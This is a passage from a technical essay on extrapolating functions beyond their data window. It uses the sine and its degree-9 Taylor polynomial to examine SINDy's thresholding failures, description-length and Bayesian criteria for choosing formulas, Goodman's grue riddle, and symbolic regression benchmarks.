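and four times that. With δ = π/2 and 20 readings, it is between 0.0007 and 0.003. With 40 readings it is at most three millionths. As δ approaches π the improvement from each extra reading disappears.

The limit on the integral has to cover the whole line, including the part without data, because a limit on the data side alone does not restrict the function's size elsewhere. In *Unbounded Growth of Band-Limited Functions*, Trefethen (2025) describes his earlier conjecture that a band-limited function that stays between −1 and 1 for all x ≤ 0 can grow no faster than exponentially for x > 0. Alex Cohen, a graduate student at MIT, disproved this by showing that there is no limit on such a function's size at any positive x. His proof uses cosh(a√x), which for negative x equals cos(a√(−x)) and so stays between −1 and 1. At x = 1 it is about 11,000 when a = 10 and about 243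 million when a = 20. Multiplying it by a fixed, rapidly decaying band-limited function gives a band-limited product with the same maximum frequency for every a.

### What a global bound does for the sine

Suppose the modeller knows that the generating function stays between −1 and 1 at every real x. This excludes T₉, which passes 1 just before x = 5.3, and every other nonconstant polynomial, because they all eventually grow without limit. No amount of noisy data from the window could exclude all of these polynomials.

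The bound still doesn't single out the sine. The function

sin x / (1 + (x/4)⁴⁰)

is analytic at every real x, never leaves the range from −1 to 1, and differs from the sine by less than 0.000002 on the window. At x = 5 it has almost vanished, while the sine is −0.96. To exclude this rival the modeller must assume something about complex inputs as well, where it has singularities at a distance of 4 from zero.

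The modeller can't get the bound from readings in the window either, because T₉ also stays between −1 and 1 there, to within 0.000004. The bound has to come from another source, such as conservation of energy, which prevents a freely swinging pendulum from rising above its release height. If a motor is driving the pendulum, that bound is wrong, and the early swings may not show this.

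## How SINDy chooses an equation, and when it returns the wrong one

Besides bounding a function's size, a modeller can restrict how it continues outside the training range by listing the terms its formula may contain. SINDy (*sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics*) recovers equations from data using such a list, called a *library*. *Discovering governing equations from data* (Brunton, Proctor and Kutz, 2015) introduces the method for systems that change over time and describes it as assuming only that the equation is *sparse*, meaning that it has few terms. *Convergence of weak-SINDy Surrogate Models* (Russo and Laiu, 2022) points out a further assumption, that the library can express the equation. If it can't, SINDy still returns an equation, which may fit the data very well.

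### The algorithm

The state of a system is a list of numbers, such as the angle and angular velocity of a pendulum. SINDy looks for a rule that uses the current state to calculate how fast each number is changing.

1. Measure the state at m different times and stack the measurements as the rows of a matrix X.
2. Measure or estimate the rates of change at the same times and stack them in a matrix Ẋ.
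3. Evaluate every library term at every measured state. Each term fills one column of a matrix Θ(X).
4. Use least squares to find the coefficients Ξ that come closest to solving Ẋ = Θ(X) Ξ. Each column of Ξ holds the coefficients of one variable's equation.
5. Delete every term whose coefficient is smaller in size than a threshold λ.
6. Refit the remaining terms by least squares. Repeat steps 5 and 6 until there is nothing left to delete.

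*Original Paper*, a tutorial for the PySINDy software package, applies SINDy to a damped oscillator with the equations ẋ = −0.1x + 2y and ẏ = −2x − 0.1y. One reading every 0.01 time units for 25 units gives 2,500 rows. The library of candidate terms contains the 21 products of x and y up to degree five, counting the constant, so the first fit has 42 coefficients across the two equations. With a threshold of 0.05, only the four correct ones remain, and they match the true values to three decimal places. Brunton and colleagues applied SINDy to the Lorenz system, a chaotic system of three variables, with 56 candidate terms per equation. SINDy kept the seven correct terms across the three equations, with coefficients within 0.03% of the true values. In both cases the library contained every term of the true equations.

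Step 2 is sensitive to noise. The simplest way to estimate a rate of change is to subtract the previous reading from the next one and divide by the time between them. With readings taken 0.01 time units apart, this multiplies the standard deviation of the noise by about 71. Brunton and colleagues therefore smooth the estimated derivatives before fitting.

Choosing λ is also difficult. Brunton and colleagues suggest trying a range of values, scoring each equation on held-out data, and choosing the point where extra terms stop improving accuracy much. The thresholds in PySINDy's worked examples run from 0.0001, for a fluid flow, to 0.85, for a system whose true coefficients all have size 1. A modeller who did not know that system's equation would have little reason to choose 0.85.

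### Fitting the sine with three powers of x

SINDy also works on static data, where y depends on x and nothing changes over time. A column of y values then takes the place of Ẋ. Suppose the data are exact readings of sin x, spread evenly over [−π, π], and the library contains x, x³ and x⁵. The first least-squares fit is

0.988x − 0.155x³ + 0.0056x⁵,

which has a root-mean-square gap of 0.0043 from the sine. A threshold of 0.05 deletes x⁵, and refitting gives

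0.857x − 0.093x³.

Both coefficients are above 0.05, so the algorithm stops, with a gap of 0.066, about fifteen times larger than before.

With a threshold of 0.1, the first round again deletes only x⁵, because the coefficient of x³ is −0.155, which exceeds the threshold in magnitude. But the refit shrinks that coefficient to −0.093, so the next round deletes x³ too. SINDy ends with the straight line 0.304x. Its gap is 0.44, which is large because the sine's root-mean-square size is only 0.71.

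*On the Convergence of the SINDy Algorithm* (Zhang and Schaeffer, 2019) gives an example in which this happens three times in a row. The true coefficients are 10, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and the threshold is 0.802, so only the last is below it. Deleting that term pushes the next coefficient below the threshold, and the deletions continue until only the term with the largest coefficient is left.

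The size of a coefficient is a poor guide to how much its term contributes. At x = π, x⁵ is about 306, so the deleted term 0.0056x⁵ contributed about 1.7, more than the sine's maximum. Coefficients also depend on the units: if the modeller records the angle in half-turns instead of radians, the same first fit has coefficients 3.10, −4.81 and 1.73, and both thresholds keep all three terms. Dividing each column of Θ by its typical size before fitting removes this dependence.

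### Adding the sine to the library

If the library also contains sin x and the readings are exact, least squares gives sin x a coefficient of 1 and each of the three powers a coefficient of 0, to within rounding, so SINDy returns the sine.

Noise makes this much harder, because the columns for x, x³, x⁵ and sin x are nearly *collinear*, meaning that a combination of some of them almost reproduces another. The only part of sin x that the powers can't imitate has a root-mean-square size of 0.0043, and the data determine the coefficient of sin x through that part alone. With 200 readings and noise of σ = 0.1, the standard error of the coefficient is

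σ / (√n × 0.0043) = 0.1 / (14.14 × 0.0043) ≈ 1.6.

The true value is 1, but the first fit could easily put it at −0.6 or 2.6, with the powers making up the difference.

The result then depends on the units. In radians, with a threshold of 0.05, the first round almost always deletes x⁵, whose coefficient is typically around 0.01. Without x⁵, the remaining powers approximate the sine less well, so the standard error of the sine's coefficient falls to about 0.11. Later rounds delete x³ and x, so SINDy returns the sine alone for about 98% of datasets. It fails when the first estimate of the sine's coefficient is within 0.05 of zero, because the first round then deletes sin x.

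SINDy would return the sine nearly as often if the quintic above had generated the data. The first estimate of the sine's coefficient would then be centred on 0 instead of 1. With a standard error of 1.6, it would fall within 0.05 of zero only 2.4% of the time, so SINDy would wrongly return the sine for the other 97.6% of datasets. By the testing bound, every method that chooses between these two functions must have a success rate of 62% or less on at least one of them. SINDy favours the sine because its threshold removes the power that the quintic needs.

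When the angle is measured in half-turns, the same threshold keeps all four terms for more than 90% of datasets. The resulting equation fits well inside the window, but its typical error is about 38 at x = 2π, where the sine is 0.

### Terms that coincide on the data

More precise measurements reduce the problems caused by near-collinearity, but they don't help when two candidate terms take the same values at every state in the data.

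Brunton and colleagues met this problem with a simulated fluid flowing past a cylinder and shedding vortices from alternate sides. They reduced the flow to three variables: x and y describe the oscillation, and z describes a shift in the average flow. In the accepted model,

ẋ = μx − ωy + Axz,

where μ, ω and A are constants. Once the flow has settled, z stays close to x² + y², so the quadratic term xz is almost equal to the cubic expression x³ + xy². When the training data included runs that started far from the settled state, SINDy found quadratic terms, which agree with the underlying equations of fluid flow. Without those runs, it returned a cubic equation. The cubic describes the settled oscillation but does not correctly describe how the flow reaches it.

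In a test run that began outside the training data, with an oscillation twice the normal size, the quadratic equation reproduced the general course of the transient but not the details. Allowing more terms gave almost perfect agreement with the simulations, but the resulting equation included higher-order terms that the accepted model does not contain.

Enlarging the library can introduce coincidences of this kind. For a linear system of three variables, Brunton and colleagues recovered the right equation with terms up to degree two or three, but adding terms of degree four or five made the answer ambiguous. The solutions involve decaying exponentials, and raising an exponential to a power gives an exponential with a different decay rate, so combinations of high powers can match the true terms. PySINDy's version of the example includes terms up to degree five and still returns the right equation,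 so the failure seems to depend on details of the fit.

### A degree-9 library and exact data

Aguilar and colleagues included SINDy in their experiment with the sine and T₉. They gave it 128 noise-free readings from [−π, π], powers up to the ninth and a very low threshold of 10⁻⁶. They also ran it with (sin x, cos x) as input instead of x. The table gives their average errors as a percentage of the average size of the correct values. "Outside" means [π, 3π].

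| Source of data | Input | Error inside | Error outside, against the sine | Error outside, against T₉ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | x | 0.0% | over 9,999% | 42.5% |
| Sine | (sin x, cos x) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| T₉ | x | 0.0% | over 9,999% | 0.0% |

Given readings of T₉, SINDy recovered T₉. Given readings of the sine and only powers of x, it found a polynomial that followed neither function outside the window. (For that polynomial, a direct calculation puts the error against the sine slightly under 10,000%, so the entry in the table is a little too high.)

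The least-squares polynomial differs from T₉ because it minimises the total squared error over the window instead of matching the sine's derivatives at zero. It is slightly less accurate than T₉ near zero but much more accurate at the edges. Its largest error on the window is about 0.00002, some 400 times smaller than the 0.0069 of T₉.

To do this, it changes all five coefficients slightly. The largest relative change is to the x⁹ coefficient, which falls by 21%, from 2.76 to 2.17 millionths. The changes almost cancel on the window. At 3π, the x⁹ terms of the two polynomials differ by about 342, and the polynomials themselves equal 487 and 796.

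The coefficient of x⁹ is about twice the threshold, so a threshold of 10⁻⁵ would have deleted the term. The next table shows the least-squares fit to exact sine values for each highest power. The correct value is 0 at both 2π and 3π.

| Odd powers kept | Root-mean-square gap on [−π, π] | Value at 2π | Value at 3π |
|---|---|---|---|
| x only | 0.44 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| up to x³ | 0.066 | −17.8 | −70 |
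| up to x⁵ | 0.0043 | 23.0 | 299 |
| up to x⁷ | 0.00016 | −13.6 | −511 |
| up to x⁹ | 0.000004 | 4.8 | 487 |

Each extra power improves the fit inside the window by a factor of at least six, yet the straight line is the most accurate of the five at both outside points. With exact data, much higher degrees would eventually give small errors at 2π and 3π as well, because the sine has no singularities. Noise prevents this. With 200 readings and noise of 0.1, the noise alone gives the quintic a typical error of 4.4 at 2π and the degree-9 polynomial a typical error of about 840.

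SINDy is designed to find short equations, but Aguilar and colleagues report that the equation behind its perfect score on (sin x, cos x) had 15 terms, although sin x alone would have been enough. The library contains all 55 products of sin x and cos x up to degree nine, counting the constant. Since sin²x + cos²x = 1, these products can be combined into many formulas for the same function. For example, sin³x + sin x cos²x equals sin x. These formulas agree at every x, so the choice between them does not affect the predictions.

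The fit is accurate outside the window because all 55 terms in the library repeat with period 2π and the window covers one full period. If the target function also has period 2π, any equation built from these terms that fits it well inside the window must fit it equally well outside. The library fails on data generated by T₉ because no combination of its terms can grow as T₉ does.

### What the theorems guarantee

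Zhang and Schaeffer prove that SINDy stops after at most as many rounds as the library has terms. If the modeller first scales the problem suitably, each round before the last also lowers the quantity

(sum of squared errors) + λ² × (number of terms kept).

The algorithm stops at a local minimum of this quantity, where no sufficiently small change to the coefficients would lower it. SINDy can stop at the global minimum, but it may stop at a worse local one. These results require that no column of Θ be an exact combination of the others, so they don't cover the 55-term library of sines and cosines. They hold for the library of x, x³ and x⁵, with or without the sine, because convergence means only that the algorithm reaches a final answer.

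Another of their results gives conditions under which SINDy finds the right terms. It assumes the data equal a combination of library terms plus a disturbance. If the disturbance is small enough, there is a threshold at which SINDy keeps exactly the right terms after one round. The size allowed depends on the *condition number* of Θ, which measures how much a small error in the data can grow in the coefficients. The condition number is large when columns of Θ are nearly collinear.

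Zhang and Schaeffer tested this with a library of five terms, only one of which was in the true equation, and 1,000 simulated datasets for each setting. With a noise variance of about 10⁻⁴, SINDy kept only the correct term in every dataset when the library's condition number was 100, in 52% of datasets when it was 10,000, and in 0.5% when it was 100,000. The library of x, x³, x⁵ and sin x has a condition number of a little over 1,000 on the window [−π, π] when its columns are scaled to equal size.

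If the true term is missing from the library, there are no correct coefficients to recover, and the recovery theorem no longer applies. Russo and Laiu study that case for *weak SINDy*, a variant that avoids estimating derivatives. It multiplies both sides of the equation by smooth functions of time, called test functions, and integrates by parts. This moves the derivative from the noisy data to the test functions, whose derivatives the modeller knows exactly.

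"Convergence of weak-SINDy Surrogate Models" shows that weak SINDy acts as a projection onto the library. If the library can express the true equation, the projection leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it replaces the equation with an approximation built from the library's terms. The paper also analyzes a simplified version with polynomial libraries and no penalty for long equations. It proves that, under a technical condition on the observed trajectory, the approximate dynamics converge to the true dynamics and the solutions stay reasonably close to the true ones.

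This guarantee is useful to someone who wants a *surrogate*, a fast stand-in for a system that is slow to simulate, but it does not make the surrogate's formula correct. The integrals also run only over the observed period, so they contain no information about states the system did not visit. Such a theorem guarantees a polynomial that closely approximates the sine on [−π, π], and the degree-9 fit shows how a polynomial like that can behave at 3π.

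### Remedies

The obvious response to a missing term is to widen the library. *Ensemble-SINDy*, a later variant, acknowledges that no library is guaranteed to describe the dynamics well. It recommends starting with simple terms, such as low-order polynomials, and adding more until the equation is both sparse and accurate. For the sine with noise of 0.1, this procedure would probably stop too early, at the quintic, which has only three terms. Its misfit of 0.0043 is far too small to notice in 200 readings, so the modeller would have no reason to try sin x.

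Some extensions of SINDy allow many more equations. *SINDy-PI* (Kaheman, Kutz and Brunton, 2020) allows ratios of polynomials and equations that don't isolate the rate of change on one side. Kaheman, Kutz and Brunton report that earlier extensions of this kind were extremely sensitive to noise and that theirs is several orders of magnitude more robust. But a wider library usually increases collinearity. In the example with 200 readings, the standard error of the sine's coefficient rises from 1.6 when the library includes powers up to x⁵ to 45 with x⁷ and about 1,900 with x⁹.

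Information criteria offer a way to choose the threshold λ, and Zhang and Schaeffer cite earlier work that used them for this. They score each candidate equation by its fit plus a penalty for every coefficient. Under the Akaike criterion, a common choice, an extra term must reduce the sum of squared errors by more than 2σ². In the noisy example without sin x in the library, adding x⁵ reduces the sum by about 87σ², so the criterion keeps the term that a threshold of 0.05 deleted. Adding x⁷ usually reduces the sum by less than 2σ². The result is the quintic, which describes the data better than the cubic but still reaches 23 at 2π, because the criterion can only rank equations that the library can express.

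Physical knowledge can do more if it restricts behaviour outside the window. Suppose the sine comes from a pendulum, whose acceleration at angle θ is proportional to −sin θ. Requiring the acceleration to be the same at θ and θ + 2π excludes the polynomials, since both angles describe the same position. The window [−π, π] then contains every position the pendulum can take, so predicting its acceleration at 3π becomes interpolation. Requiring only that the equation conserve energy would not exclude the polynomials, because any frictionless equation in which acceleration depends only on angle conserves some form of energy. The requirement that acceleration repeat every 2π would be wrong for a weight hanging from a twisted wire, where an extra full turn adds to the twist.

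Ensemble methods run SINDy on many resampled versions of the data and record how often each term appears and how much its coefficient varies. This can reveal an unstable equation. For example, with sin x in the library and angles in half-turns, the sine's coefficient would vary by about 1.6 from one fit to the next. But in radians with a threshold of 0.05, sin x would appear in about 98% of the fits whether the sine or the quintic had generated the data. If the library lacked sin x, nearly all the fits would return a cubic close to 0.857x − 0.093x³. Because the fits all share the same library and window, their agreement is weak evidence that the equation is right.

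Interval estimates have similar limits. With the full library of x, x³, x⁵ and sin x, a 95% confidence interval for the sine's coefficient extends about 3.2 either side of the estimate. It usually contains both 0 and 1, correctly indicating that we can't tell from the data whether the sine belongs in the equation. For predictions, the choice of library matters more than the noise. At 2π, a typical 95% interval from the quintic runs from 14 to 32 and excludes the true value of 0. Adding sin x to the library widens the interval to about 74 either side of the prediction, which then contains the true value about 95% of the time.

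The modeller also has to calculate the interval before deleting any terms. In the radian example, after SINDy removes the three powers, the usual formula gives the sine's coefficient a standard error of 0.01, as if the powers had never been candidates.

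## Whether simplicity can choose the right formula

SINDy builds equations from a fixed list of terms. *Symbolic regression* is a wider search for an explicit formula, in which a program can combine operations such as addition, multiplication and sine in any order. Many formulas fit any finite dataset, so the program needs another way to choose among them. Most programs favour short formulas, much as SINDy's threshold does, so on the window [−π, π] they usually return sin x rather than T₉. Whether this is a reason to believe that sin x is the right formula depends on how length is measured.

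### Description length

*Description length* is the number of bits needed to write down a formula and then the data, using the formula to encode it. A formula that fits better leaves smaller errors to record, so a longer formula can give a smaller total if it improves the fit enough.

Baig and Gillani (2026), in *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations*, give an explicit code for the formula, which they treat as a tree whose nodes are operations, variables and constants. For example, sin x has two nodes. Each node takes log₂ of the number of possible symbols at that position, in bits. Each fitted constant adds another log₂(10/10⁻⁶), or about 23 bits, because they allow sizes up to 10 and a precision of one millionth.

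Their nine operations are +, −, ×, ÷, sin, cos, exp, log and powers. Adding x and "a constant" gives 11 symbols, or 3.5 bits per node. With only the four arithmetic operations, there are six symbols and each node takes 2.6 bits. The table applies both codes to the sine and to odd polynomials in nested form, such as x·(a + x·x·b) for the cubic. The last column gives the average number of bits that each formula's misfit adds for 200 readings of the sine with noise of 0.1.

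| Formula | Nodes | Constants | Bits, sine allowed | Bits, arithmetic only | Bits for misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin x | 2 | 0 | 7 | impossible | 0 |
| Cubic | 9 | 2 | 78 | 70 | 63 |
| Quintic | 15 | 3 | 122 | 109 | 0.3 |
| Degree 9 | 27 | 5 | 210 | 186 | under 0.1 |

If the sine is allowed, sin x has the lowest total by more than 100 bits. Almost none of that margin comes from the readings, which on average favour the sine over T₉ by only 0.04 bits. If only arithmetic is allowed, no finite formula equals the sine, because a ratio of polynomials that repeats forever must be a constant. The quintic has the lowest total of the three polynomials, at 109 bits, but it reaches 23 at 2π, where the sine is 0.

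T₉ and the sine have essentially the same length in a third vocabulary, which includes a summation sign and factorials. In this vocabulary, T₉ is the sum of (−1)ᵏx²ᵏ⁺¹/(2k+1)! for k from 0 to 4, with no fitted constants, and replacing the 4 with ∞ gives the sine.

### Goodman's objection

Nelson Goodman made the general point in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing *grue* if it is examined before some future time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so every one has also been grue. The same observations therefore fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two statements disagree about the color of any emerald not examined before t.

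Grue seems more complicated than green to people who start with the words green and blue, because they have to mention a time to define it. Goodman also defined *bleen*, which applies to things examined before t if they are blue and to other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen would have to mention a time to define green, as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen".

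The same construction works for functions. Let S(x) equal sin x on the window and T₉(x) outside it, and let P(x) equal T₉(x) on the window and sin x outside it. In a vocabulary where S and P are basic, S(x) takes two nodes, while the sine has to be written as "S(x) on the window and P(x) elsewhere". S agrees with the sine at every input in the window, so a rule that picks the shortest formula would pick S.

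Algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest computer program, partly limits how much the choice of language matters. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest program for an object by at most the length of a translator, which is the same for every object. If data that distinguish two candidates keep arriving, they eventually outweigh this fixed amount. Readings from the window never distinguish S from the sine, so they can't outweigh the choice of language.

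### Replies to Goodman

Goodman's own answer was that we project "green" into the future because people have successfully used it, and other words that pick out the same things, in many past predictions. He called this *entrenchment*. Later philosophers, including W. V. Quine and David Lewis, appealed instead to *natural* kinds or properties. On this view, some predicates match real divisions in the world, and simplicity counts only when we measure it using those predicates.

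The sine has some claim to being the natural choice here, because it is the solution of y″ = −y, the equation for an ideal spring, that starts at 0 with slope 1. T₉ also solves a short equation, since its tenth derivative is zero, but it takes ten starting values to single it out. The sine is therefore short in at least two different vocabularies. But which terms are natural depends on the subject. The height of a ball thrown in a vacuum is a quadratic in time, and a modeller who insisted on sines there would be wrong. Which terms are natural for a new system is a large part of what the modeller hopes to learn.

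In a 1994 paper in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued that simplicity matters because it improves predictive accuracy. They measured simplicity by counting adjustable constants instead of symbols. Their argument rests on a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which is also the basis of the Akaike criterion's penalty for each coefficient. For 200 readings with noise of 0.1, fitting the one constant in a·sin x adds a typical error of about 0.007 inside the window, compared with about 0.016 for fitting the five coefficients of an odd degree-9 polynomial.

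This explains why extra constants are a liability without assuming that nature is simple. It does not favor either the sine or T₉, though, because a·sin x and a·T₉(x) each have one adjustable constant. Scott DeVito objected in 1997 that the argument presupposes a solution to Goodman's riddle. Akaike's theorem also applies only to new data from the same source as the old, so the errors of 0.007 and 0.016 apply only inside the window. The fitted degree-9 polynomial is far less accurate at 2π.

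A Bayesian can state the preference openly, as a *prior*: a probability assigned to every formula before seeing the data. The prior still has to come from somewhere. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, took theirs from a corpus of existing equations. If n(o) is the number of times operation o occurs in a formula m, their prior is

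p(m) ∝ exp[−Σ (α(o)·n(o) + β(o)·n(o)²)],

where the sum runs over all operations. They set the constants α and β so that the average number of uses of each operation, and its variation, match the corpus. This is close to entrenchment turned into arithmetic, because an operation is cheap if people have often written it down before.

### When the true formula can be learned

With this prior, Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues asked when data are good enough to pick the true formula out of all possible ones. They score each formula by

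H(m) = −ln L + ((k + 1)/2)·ln N − ln p(m),

where L is the likelihood of the data with the best-fitting constants, k is the number of constants and N the number of readings. H is approximately the description length in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits), and the formula with the lowest H is the most probable one given the data.

For their main experiments they drew two formulas from the prior. They picked values of two inputs at random between −2 and 2, computed the output and added Gaussian noise. They made datasets of 25 to 400 points at many noise levels. A program called the Bayesian machine scientist then explored the space of formulas by repeatedly changing a symbol, adding a term or replacing a block of the current formula. It accepted or rejected each change by a rule that makes it visit formulas in proportion to their probability. They called the true formula *learnable* from a dataset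 if the program found nothing with a lower H.

In one set of experiments, with 40 datasets of 100 points at each noise level, the true formula always ranked first when noise was low. Once the noise reached about 0.6, other formulas ranked above it on some datasets, and above 2 they did so on almost all. *Trivial* formulas, meaning a constant or a single input with no operations, were almost absent below 2 but made up most of the formulas the program visited above about 3. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues compared this abrupt change to a phase transition in physics.

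They estimate the transition by comparing the true formula with a trivial one. Let δ be the root-mean-square gap between these two, Δ the extra length −ln p of the true formula, and k its number of constants. For large N, the true formula wins on average while the noise σ is below

δ·√N / √(2Δ + (k − 1)·ln N).

Rearranged, this condition requires the ratio t = √N·δ/σ from the testing bound to exceed √(2Δ + (k − 1)·ln N). Identifying a longer true formula therefore takes more evidence. The estimate is an upper limit because a formula of intermediate length may be preferred to the true one at lower noise. At any fixed noise level, the true formula can be learned with enough data.

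Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues say that beyond the transition no method can learn the true formula from the data alone. This claim holds only relative to the prior, because a program that always returned the sine, whatever the data, would be right whenever the sine was the true formula.

The sine and T₉ show how much the choice depends on the prior. If the sine generated the data, it is both shorter and the better fit, so T₉ is almost never chosen. If T₉ generated the data, it has to overcome its greater length. By the code in the table, it is 203 bits, or 141 nats, longer than the sine, so t has to exceed √(2 × 141), or about 16.8, ignoring the rounding of T₉'s coefficients. With noise of 0.1, that takes 1.1 million readings, about 26 times as many as a direct comparison of the two formulas needs for 95% success. With 200 readings, the noise has to be below about 0.0013. If the data don't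 meet these requirements, choosing by description length returns the sine whichever function produced them.

The results for predictions differed from those for formulas. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues tested each chosen formula on new data from the same range, where the typical prediction error cannot fall below the noise level.

- At low noise the chosen formula was the true one, and its error matched this floor. A small neural network's error stopped falling at some point, because the network could not interpolate perfectly between the training points.
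- At high noise the chosen formula was wrong, but its error again matched the floor. The noise was so large that the difference between formulas hardly mattered.
- Near the transition the chosen formula did worse than the floor. Several wrong formulas could have a lower H than the true one there, and they were wrong by enough to matter.

When the noise is high, a modeller could get the best possible test score with the wrong formula. All the test points lay between −2 and 2, so the experiments don't measure how large that formula's errors would be outside that range.

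### How programs choose in practice

Few programs compute a full description length. An early alternative was the equation learner, a neural network whose units compute sines, cosines and products, so one can read a formula off the trained weights. Sahoo, Lampert and Martius (2018), in *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control*, added division and trained many such networks with different penalties on the number of connections. They chose the network with the lowest sum of two squared scores, one for error on held-out data from the training range and one for the number of active units.

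This rule often picked the wrong network. Sahoo and colleagues tried adding 40 labelled points from outside the training range to the selection step. Counting units made the choice worse when these points were available, so they stopped counting them. The typical error outside the range fell from 0.27 to 0.02 on one randomly generated formula and from 0.14 to 0.04 on another. Neither rule found a satisfactory answer for two of the eight formulas. They suspect that the number of units is a poor measure of simplicity, because a network can express the right function through a trigonometric identity that has more terms.

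During training, they also assumed that the formula's output should stay within ±10 outside the training range. At regular intervals, they drew unlabelled inputs from the whole range where they expected to use the formula and penalised any output beyond that limit. Like a global bound on a function's size, this penalty counts heavily against polynomials such as T₉, but it helps only if the limit is right.

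PySR, a widely used program, evolves a population of formulas by mutation and recombination and keeps the most accurate one it has found at each level of complexity. Ramlan and Kronberger (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?*, describe the score it uses to pick from this list. A formula's score is the drop in the logarithm of the error from the next simpler formula on the list, divided by the number of nodes added. PySR picks the formula with the highest score.

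For noise-free readings of T₉ and a list holding only a constant, sin x and T₉, this score alone selects sin x, even though sin x does not fit the data exactly. Moving from the constant to sin x adds one node and cuts the mean squared error from 0.5 to 0.0000026, which gives sin x a score of 12.2. Moving from sin x to T₉ adds 25 nodes, so T₉ scores only 2.2 even if the error drops to 10⁻³⁰.

Choosing the formula with the lowest error would return T₉ in that case, but with noisy data it tends to pick needlessly long formulas. Ramlan and Kronberger used both rules on six datasets. They used the lowest-error formula to label extra points in sparsely sampled regions, then ran PySR again with those points included. The formula chosen by the score then did better in sparse regions on all six datasets, though on two of them by less than 2%. The shorter formulas may have left out something useful.

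Newer programs guide the search with a neural network trained on many equations. Morales and Sheppard (2025), in *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression*, first fit an ordinary network to the data. A second network then generates a formula for how the output depends on each input separately, and an evolutionary search merges these formulas. They point out that evolutionary searches waste computation on formulas that are written differently but are nearly equivalent on the range under study. This near-equivalence also means that the formula the program returns depends partly on which one the search happens to reach.

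*MOSAIC-SR* (Zheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a network trained on synthetic equations to propose outlines of formulas. The program fills in the variables and constants, then improves 24 candidates in parallel by small edits. It considers brevity in its final choice only when some candidate fits almost perfectly, with a squared error below 10⁻¹⁵ of the data's variance, in which case it returns the candidate with the fewest operations. Otherwise it returns the most accurate one.

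### Accuracy and recovery on benchmarks

Benchmarks with known answers show that a method can fit the data well without finding the right formula. On 30 easy physics equations, Zheng and colleagues found that one evolutionary method, SBP-GP, fitted 87% almost perfectly but returned the correct formula for 8%. Their own program fitted 97% and recovered 85%. On 12 standard test formulas, PySR and MOSAIC-SR each fitted 92%, but PySR recovered 8% and MOSAIC-SR 75%.

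One of those 12 is the polynomial x⁶ + x⁵ + x⁴ + x³ + x² + x. For it, an evolutionary program called Operon returned 0.263·exp(3.12x) − 0.250. SR4MDL, which searches for the formula with the shortest estimated description, returned nearly the same formula, with π in place of 3.12. At x = 1 the polynomial is 6 and Operon's formula gives 5.7, but at x = 3 the polynomial is 1,092 and Operon's formula gives 3,074. The polynomial is the correct formula here, even though SR4MDL's is shorter and contains a famous constant.

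Two other comparisons from 2026 measured error outside the training range directly. Garmaev, Gauché and Fink (2026), in *Complex Equation Learner*, trained four methods on 128 noise-free points with inputs between −2 and 2, then tested them on inputs between 2 and 4 in absolute value. They ran each method five times on ten formulas. For a formula with a square root, SINDy lacked the necessary term, and its mean squared error rose from 0.13 inside the training range to 130 outside. PySR, which could build the term, had errors of about 10⁻¹³ in both regions. For a ratio of two quadratics, PySR's error rose from 0.00005 inside to 2.1 outside, even though it had the necessary operations.

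Garmaev and colleagues use low error outside the training range as a practical proxy for finding the true formula. Their design supports this use, because each target is a compact formula and the data have no noise. They also report that sines remain hard for equation learners trained by gradient descent. Unless the starting frequency is close to the right one, the gradients from different data points push it in opposite directions and largely cancel.

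Baig and Gillani used data from 133 simulated systems, mostly standard textbook ones. The noise was 10% of the spread of the signal. To test outside the training range, they drew starting conditions and physical parameters from three times that range. Errors in the table are fractions of the size of the true signal.

| Method | Correct formula | Error inside | Error outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymLang (their method) | 83.7% | 0.031 | 0.063 |
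| PySR | 61.3% | 0.074 | 0.162 |
| DSR | 57.2% | 0.089 | 0.201 |
| AI Feynman | 51.8% | 0.102 | 0.238 |
| SINDy | 34.9% | 0.143 | 0.341 |

Error roughly doubles outside the training range for every method, so the ranking inside the range predicts the ranking outside it. This increase is much milder than anything in the sine example, but these averages over many systems can hide a few formulas that diverge badly.

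The same study has the most direct evidence that brevity helps. SymLang picks formulas by description length. When Baig and Gillani made it pick by fit alone, it recovered 69.1% of the formulas instead of 83.7%, and its error outside the training range rose from 0.063 to 0.097. Removing the physical constraints on which formulas it could consider, such as matching units, did slightly more harm, lowering recovery to 66.2% and raising the error to 0.114. Scientists wrote most of these equations with the same operations the program uses, and kept them because they were short. The result therefore supports preferring short formulas on problems that resemble known physics, but by the no-free-lunch theorems, no experiment could support that preference for every possible problem.

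SymLang can also return several formulas with a weight for each. For some slightly nonlinear oscillators, it spread the weight over several formulas because polynomial and trigonometric versions fitted the training data equally well. For the sine and T₉, weights based on description length would still go almost entirely to the sine. To learn what the readings alone support, a user would have to look at the fit separately from the length.

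### Data made from Taylor polynomials

Zheng and colleagues also ran a test very close to the sine and T₉ case. They cut off the Taylor series of log(x + 1) after the power 2, 5, 7 or 10 and generated a dataset from each of the four polynomials. They did the same with the sine, whose series cut off at 10 is T₉ because it has no tenth power. The table shows the formulas MOSAIC-SR returned, with constants rounded.

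| Series cut off at | Data from the log(x + 1) series | Data from the sine series |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | x − 0.5x² | x |
| 5 | the degree-5 polynomial | the degree-5 polynomial |
| 7 | log(x + 1.00007) | 0.9952·sin x |
| 10 | log(0.99998x + 1) | sin(0.9992x) |

For the shorter series, it returned exactly the polynomial that had produced the data. For the longer ones, it returned a logarithm or a sine, with a constant slightly off to compensate for part of the difference.

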